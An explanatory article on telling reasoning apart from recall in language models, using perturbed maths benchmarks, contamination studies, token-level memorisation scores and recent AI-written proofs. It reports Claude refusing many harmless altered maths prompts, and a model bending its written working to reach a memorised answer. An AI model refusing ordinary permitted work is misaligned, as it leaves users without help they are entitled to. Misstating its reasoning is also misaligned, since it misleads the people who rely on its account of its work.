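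| Steps in the question | Edited memory, immediate answer | Edited memory, chain of thought | Best rival method, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 9.5% | 36.9% | 12.6% |
| Three | 2.8% | 20.1% | 4.6% |
| Four | 5.5% | 15.1% | 9.7% |

With chain of thought, accuracy fell with the number of steps at about the rate expected from accumulating errors. If each step independently succeeded 61% of the time, accuracy would be 37%, 23% and 14% on questions with two, three and four steps. But when answering immediately, all eight editing methods did better on four-step questions than on three-step ones, so the groups of questions must differ in more than the number of steps.

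After 5,000 edits to its stored facts, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six other tests, mostly short judgements about language. This suggests that the stored facts are largely separable from the abilities these tests measure, but the tests don't include long chains of reasoning.

Chain of thought probably helps so much because the memory responds only to words in the text. Once the model has written "United Kingdom", the lookup can find the edited entry for that country's head of state. If the model has to answer at once, the bridge entity never appears in the text, so nothing triggers that entry. An ordinary transformer can fail on two-step questions because the layers that store the second fact have already run by the time the model identifies the bridge entity. Engram's second table runs later, in layer 15, but its row numbers also come from the text, so it can't look up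 a country that the model has identified only in its activations.

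## How much success on hard reasoning tests is recall

Cai and colleagues could check whether a model was reasoning with the right facts because they had put those facts into its memory. Researchers who use a published test rarely have that control. Most companies don't release their training data, so it is hard to rule out contamination as a partial cause of a high score.

### Changing a problem so that the remembered answer is wrong

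In the main test for recall, researchers make a small edit to a problem that changes its correct answer, as Xie, Huang and colleagues did with knights-and-knaves puzzles. In an invented example from school maths, Maya buys 6 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 5 pens. How many pens does she have left? The answer is 6 × 4 − 5, or 19. Researchers use several kinds of edit, which differ in what they change besides the answer.

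| Edit | Correct answer | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Maya gives away 7 pens instead of 5 | 17 | Almost none |
| She buys 38 boxes of 17 pens | 641 | The multiplication is harder |
| She gives away 2 whole boxes instead of 5 pens | 16 | The original method no longer works |
| She has 19 pens left, and the question is how many each box held | 4 | The solver has to work backwards, and 19 is now in the question |
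| Some words contain typing errors | 19 | The question is harder to read |

A model that still answers 19 after the first edit has probably recalled the original answer, while one that answers 18 has more likely made a slip. Both answers lower accuracy, so a drop in accuracy is weaker evidence of recall than a repeat of the original answer.

Accuracy can also drop because an edit makes the problem harder. If a model multiplies one-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time and two-digit numbers 85% of the time, replacing one-digit numbers with two-digit ones lowers its accuracy by about 14 points even if it has never seen the problem. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) raises this objection to edits that change numbers, and instead changes the structure of the text in 13 ways. Every model with downloadable weights did worse on the altered problems, while the leading commercial models mostly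 maintained their accuracy. Claude was the exception because it refused many of the altered prompts, which lowered its score for a reason unrelated to recall.

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), one kind of typing error lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on 100 of GSM8K's school maths problems from 97% to 82%, even though the correct answers stayed the same. The drop therefore can't have come from repeating memorised answers that no longer applied. But the errors could have stopped the model from recognising problems it had memorised, so the result doesn't rule out recall.

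### From multiplication to contaminated benchmarks

Early studies found large failures in models that are now old. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) reported in *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. They also broke multiplications into smaller steps and checked whether the same steps, with the same numbers, appeared in a fine-tuned model's training data. Such matches were more common in the model's correct answers than in its wrong ones. This suggested that the model was combining steps from its training data instead of following the whole procedure, although those steps may also have been easier.

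GSM-Symbolic (2024), the set of GSM8K variants Hong and colleagues used in their steering experiments, showed that accuracy tended to fall when the names and numbers in a problem changed. Adding a sentence that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered scores by up to 65%. Distraction explains that drop better than recall does, because a model that recalled the original answer would still have been correct.

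In a more recent test with new names and numbers, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) found smaller changes. Accuracy fell by 4.6 points for Qwen2.5, 1.8 for Gemma 3 and 0.7 for Llama 3.1. The variants came from only 100 templates, all derived from GSM8K, so the models might have seen something similar in training.

A model can also memorise a method and apply it where it doesn't belong. For MATH-Perturb (2025), Huang and colleagues rewrote each of 279 difficult competition problems in two ways. The original method still worked on the first version but not on the second. OpenAI's o1-mini was about 16 points less accurate on the second version than on the originals, and some models still applied the original method to it. In Maya's case, that would mean answering the third edit with 6 × 4 − 2, or 22. A search for repeats of 19 would miss this error, even though it comes from something learned in training.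 The rewritten problems may also have been harder, so misapplied methods may not explain the whole drop.

Contamination can make a training method look better than it is. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards during reinforcement learning. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21 points, compared with about 29 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the model can't have learned new mathematics from them.

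Wu and colleagues (2025) gave this model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen model could not complete any of the problems published more recently. Random rewards did not improve its performance on newly generated calculations, but correct rewards did. The gain on MATH-500 may therefore have come partly from making memorised answers easier to retrieve. Shao and colleagues had suggested that the random rewards strengthened the model's existing habit of reasoning in computer code, and both explanations could be partly right.

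### How often newer models repeat the original answer

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested three models for recall on school maths problems in 11 languages. For each model, they selected the problems it could solve at least once in ten attempts without writing out any reasoning, because recall seemed most likely there. They then changed one number in each problem and measured how often the model still gave the original answer.

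| Model | English, immediate answer | English, written reasoning | Swahili, immediate answer | Swahili, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 31% | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 27% | 16% | 47% | 22% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 32% | 20% | 37% | 22% |

In both languages, every model repeated the original answer less often when it wrote out its reasoning. The figures are upper limits on recall, because about 10% of the edited problems still had the same answer. They also apply only to problems that the models could already answer immediately, which are the ones they are most likely to have memorised.

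Models repeat the original answer much less often across whole tests. In *ReverseMath*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reversed problems, as in the fourth edit to Maya's problem, and tested 20 models on them. The models gave the original answer to 2.9% of the reversed problems from MATH-500, 1.1% from the 2024 AIME (an American mathematics competition) and 0.4% from the 2025 AIME. The decline on newer tests is what one would expect if models had seen more of the older problems in training.

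In one case, a model correctly calculated the new answer, −1, from 100 − 101. It then wrote that a length can't be negative and that "100-|-1|=20", and gave the original answer of 20. The correct result of that calculation is 99, so the model seems to have adjusted its working to reach a memorised number. However, minus one foot is an odd answer, so there was some reason to doubt it.

A model can repeat the original answer without recalling it, because the reversed problem includes that answer as one of its facts. For example, a model can copy 19 from the question about Maya without having seen the problem before. The wording also affects how often models repeat the answer. When Zhao and colleagues reversed GSM8K problems by a fixed rule that left the original question in the prompt, models repeated the original answer 5.7% of the time. This fell to 1.4% after a language model rewrote the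 reversed problems to read naturally.

Reversing a problem also changes its difficulty, sometimes making it easier. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy rose from 4.6% to 36.8% on the 2025 AIME, while DeepSeek-R1-32B's fell from 56.8% to 37.5% on the 2024 AIME. Accuracy may have risen in some cases because Zhao and colleagues kept only the reversed problems that Gemini 3 Flash could solve, which would remove many of the hardest. They describe their evidence for memorisation as suggestive rather than conclusive.

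Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, separated familiarity from recall more carefully. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and wrote 12 questions about each. They replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, but kept the structure of each text and the reasoning it required. A question about the Apollo programme, for example, became one about an invented programme with different dates.

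All nine models did worse on the invented versions. On reasoning questions whose answers had changed, their scores fell by an average of 6.5 to 8.1 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell by 7.8. But only 1.0–3.2% of the models' wrong answers to these questions were the answers that had been right for the real subject. For Claude, that is about 6 or 7 out of 325.

Familiar content therefore helped the models in some way other than supplying whole answers. Real names may be easier for them to track, or they may use prior knowledge of a subject to check their reading of the text. Accuracy also fell for all nine models on questions that only required finding a changed answer in the text, although three of these drops were small enough to be due to chance. So at least part of the benefit of familiarity is not specific to reasoning.

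Memorised facts may also interfere with reasoning. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced some of the names and numbers in a text with invented ones, accuracy fell until about half were invented, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. Unfamiliarity alone should have made accuracy keep falling. In a half-invented text, facts the model has memorised about the real names can contradict the text.

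Chain of thought did not remove the advantage of familiar material. OLMo 3 7B Think, which writes out its reasoning, scored 15.0 points higher than the ordinary version on reasoning questions about real subjects and 12.6 points higher on questions about invented ones, so the gap between the two widened by 2.4 points.

*Reveree* (2026) shows why researchers should measure recall separately from sensitivity to wording. It tested AI agents on two collections of security challenges in which the agent must analyse a program to find a hidden string, called a flag. On picoCTF, agents could recall some flags from the challenge descriptions alone, yet renaming and paraphrasing the challenges changed the success rate by at most 5 points. These edits leave the flag unchanged, so a model that has memorised it can still give the right answer. On NYU-CTF, agents recalled very little, but the same edits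 lowered the success rate. On both collections, agents still solved most of the challenges they had solved before the edits.

### Tracing errors to patterns in the training text

These tests judge whole answers, but a long solution can fail because of a single wrong token. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* gives an example in which a model should calculate 3 × 12 = 36 but writes 3 × 3 = 9. It does the remaining sums correctly and reaches a total of 46 instead of 73. The August 2025 study introduced a method called STIM, which checks whether each token in the reasoning follows patterns that are common in the training data:

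1. Record the 20 tokens the model considers most likely at that point, with their probabilities.
2. Count how often each of them occurs in the training text together with part of the current context.
3. Compare the two rankings.

score = rank correlation between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the training text

A score of 1 means the model ranks the candidates exactly in order of frequency, and a score near 0 means its ranking is unrelated to frequency. STIM calculates the score for three parts of the context: the words immediately before the token, influential words earlier in the model's answer, and influential words in the question. The highest of the three is the token's memorisation score.

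In one counting task, the model wrongly wrote that a fruit was "appearing 5 times" in a list. The "5" had a score of 0.81 for the words immediately before it, 0.24 for the earlier answer and 0.03 for the question. "Appearing 5" is a common phrase in the training text, so the model may have continued the phrase instead of counting.

The researchers applied STIM to OLMo 2 13B, whose training text is public. By this measure, memorisation was greater in school maths and formula calculation than in counting and capitalisation. The first two tasks are more complex because each step builds on earlier results, while the steps in the other two are mostly independent.

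But the score measures agreement with common patterns, which is broader than storing particular training examples. In the training text, "3 + 4 =" is surely followed by 7 more often than by 8, so a model that calculates the sum correctly can also get a high score. Maths contains many such expressions, which may explain some of the difference between tasks. The difference may equally reflect real dependence on stored sums, which would fit Merullo and colleagues' finding that their model lost arithmetic ability after they edited its weights.

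The researchers linked memorisation scores to errors by examining the first faulty step in each wrong solution. One model located that step, and GPT-4o identified the wrong tokens. In school maths problems, the token with the highest memorisation score was one of the wrong ones 45.5% of the time, compared with 15.8% for a token chosen at random. For counting, the figures were 21.0% and 10.1%. High scores are therefore useful for detecting likely errors, especially in complex tasks.

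The study also reports that patterns in the immediately preceding words were the main source of memorisation for up to 67% of wrong tokens. STIM names whichever of the three sources has the highest score, even if all three scores are low, so this figure doesn't show that memorisation caused those errors. To establish a cause, researchers would have to weaken the pattern and see whether the model then chose the right token.

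Correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones on ordinary problems, particularly in the two complex tasks, but lower scores when the researchers made the problems unusual. One change multiplied each number by a prime and added another prime, so 10 animals could become 17 × 10 + 23, or 193. Other changes used decimals or binary numbers. Accuracy on the maths problems fell from 82.0% to 25.6%, but much of that drop could come from harder arithmetic.

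These results fit poorly with the claim that memorisation serves simple tasks and hinders complex ones. In complex problems, common patterns accompanied correct reasoning when the problems were familiar and errors when they were not. The simplest task gives the claim some support. The model capitalised 87.5% of book titles correctly when it answered immediately, probably because it had memorised many of them, but only 26.7% when it wrote out its reasoning. STIM doesn't examine neurons, so it can't show whether monosemantic ones contributed to either result.

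### Proofs that nobody had written before

Researchers can rule out recall of a whole answer by giving a model a problem that nobody has solved. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how many arithmetic operations certain calculations need.

The conjecture compares two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are:

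determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For larger tables, both quantities combine products that take one number from each row and column. The determinant subtracts some of these products, while the permanent adds them all. Although the permanent looks simpler, no fast way to calculate it was known, whereas the work needed for the determinant grows only as a fixed power of the table's size. The new proofs establish that no fixed power is enough for the permanent if one uses only additions and multiplications. Lance Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the minimum from Anthropic's proof for a table with n rows:

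number of operations ≥ 2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

Here c is a positive constant. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), OpenAI's proof has an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3, which gives a slightly weaker limit. Both companies also supplied versions of their proofs for Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

No proof existed in the training data, so neither model can have recalled one. A less prominent problem might already be solved in a paper that nobody has connected with it, but that is hardly plausible for a conjecture that complexity theorists had worked on for over 40 years.

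The models may still have drawn heavily on known techniques. Fortnow says Anthropic's proof uses a variant of a tool from the mathematician Volker Strassen to split the problem into two cases. The proof settles one case with an argument about matrix rank and the other by diagonalisation, which constructs something that differs from every item on a list. Aaronson calls diagonalisation "the oldest trick in the book", but notes that in both proofs it follows a highly nontrivial step that compresses the problem.

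Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reports in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that, according to the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur, the advance goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians previously had. That doesn't contradict Fortnow's account, because a new argument can connect old tools in a way nobody had managed before. But it is hard to say how much of the proof is recombination, since there is no agreed way to measure how far a new argument is from the known results it uses.

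Language models have had other mathematical successes besides VP ≠ VNP. A few days earlier, Aaronson, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), described a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge obtained with Anthropic's models, along with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. In the title, Aaronson mocks the 2021 phrase "stochastic parrots", which portrays language models as merely repeating their training text. Fortnow reported in *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI had released solutions to 372 open mathematical problems in October.

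OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received, so it must have attempted more than 3,700. It may have solved the ones that known techniques came closest to solving. Researchers could test this by asking experts, before the system attempts any problem, to rate how close existing methods come to solving each one, and then comparing success rates across the ratings.

These models have stored a great deal of mathematics, and they still completed very long chains of dependent steps. We can't tell from a finished proof whether they would have done better with less memorisation. Lean can confirm that each step follows from the last, but the proof doesn't record which neurons or circuits produced it.
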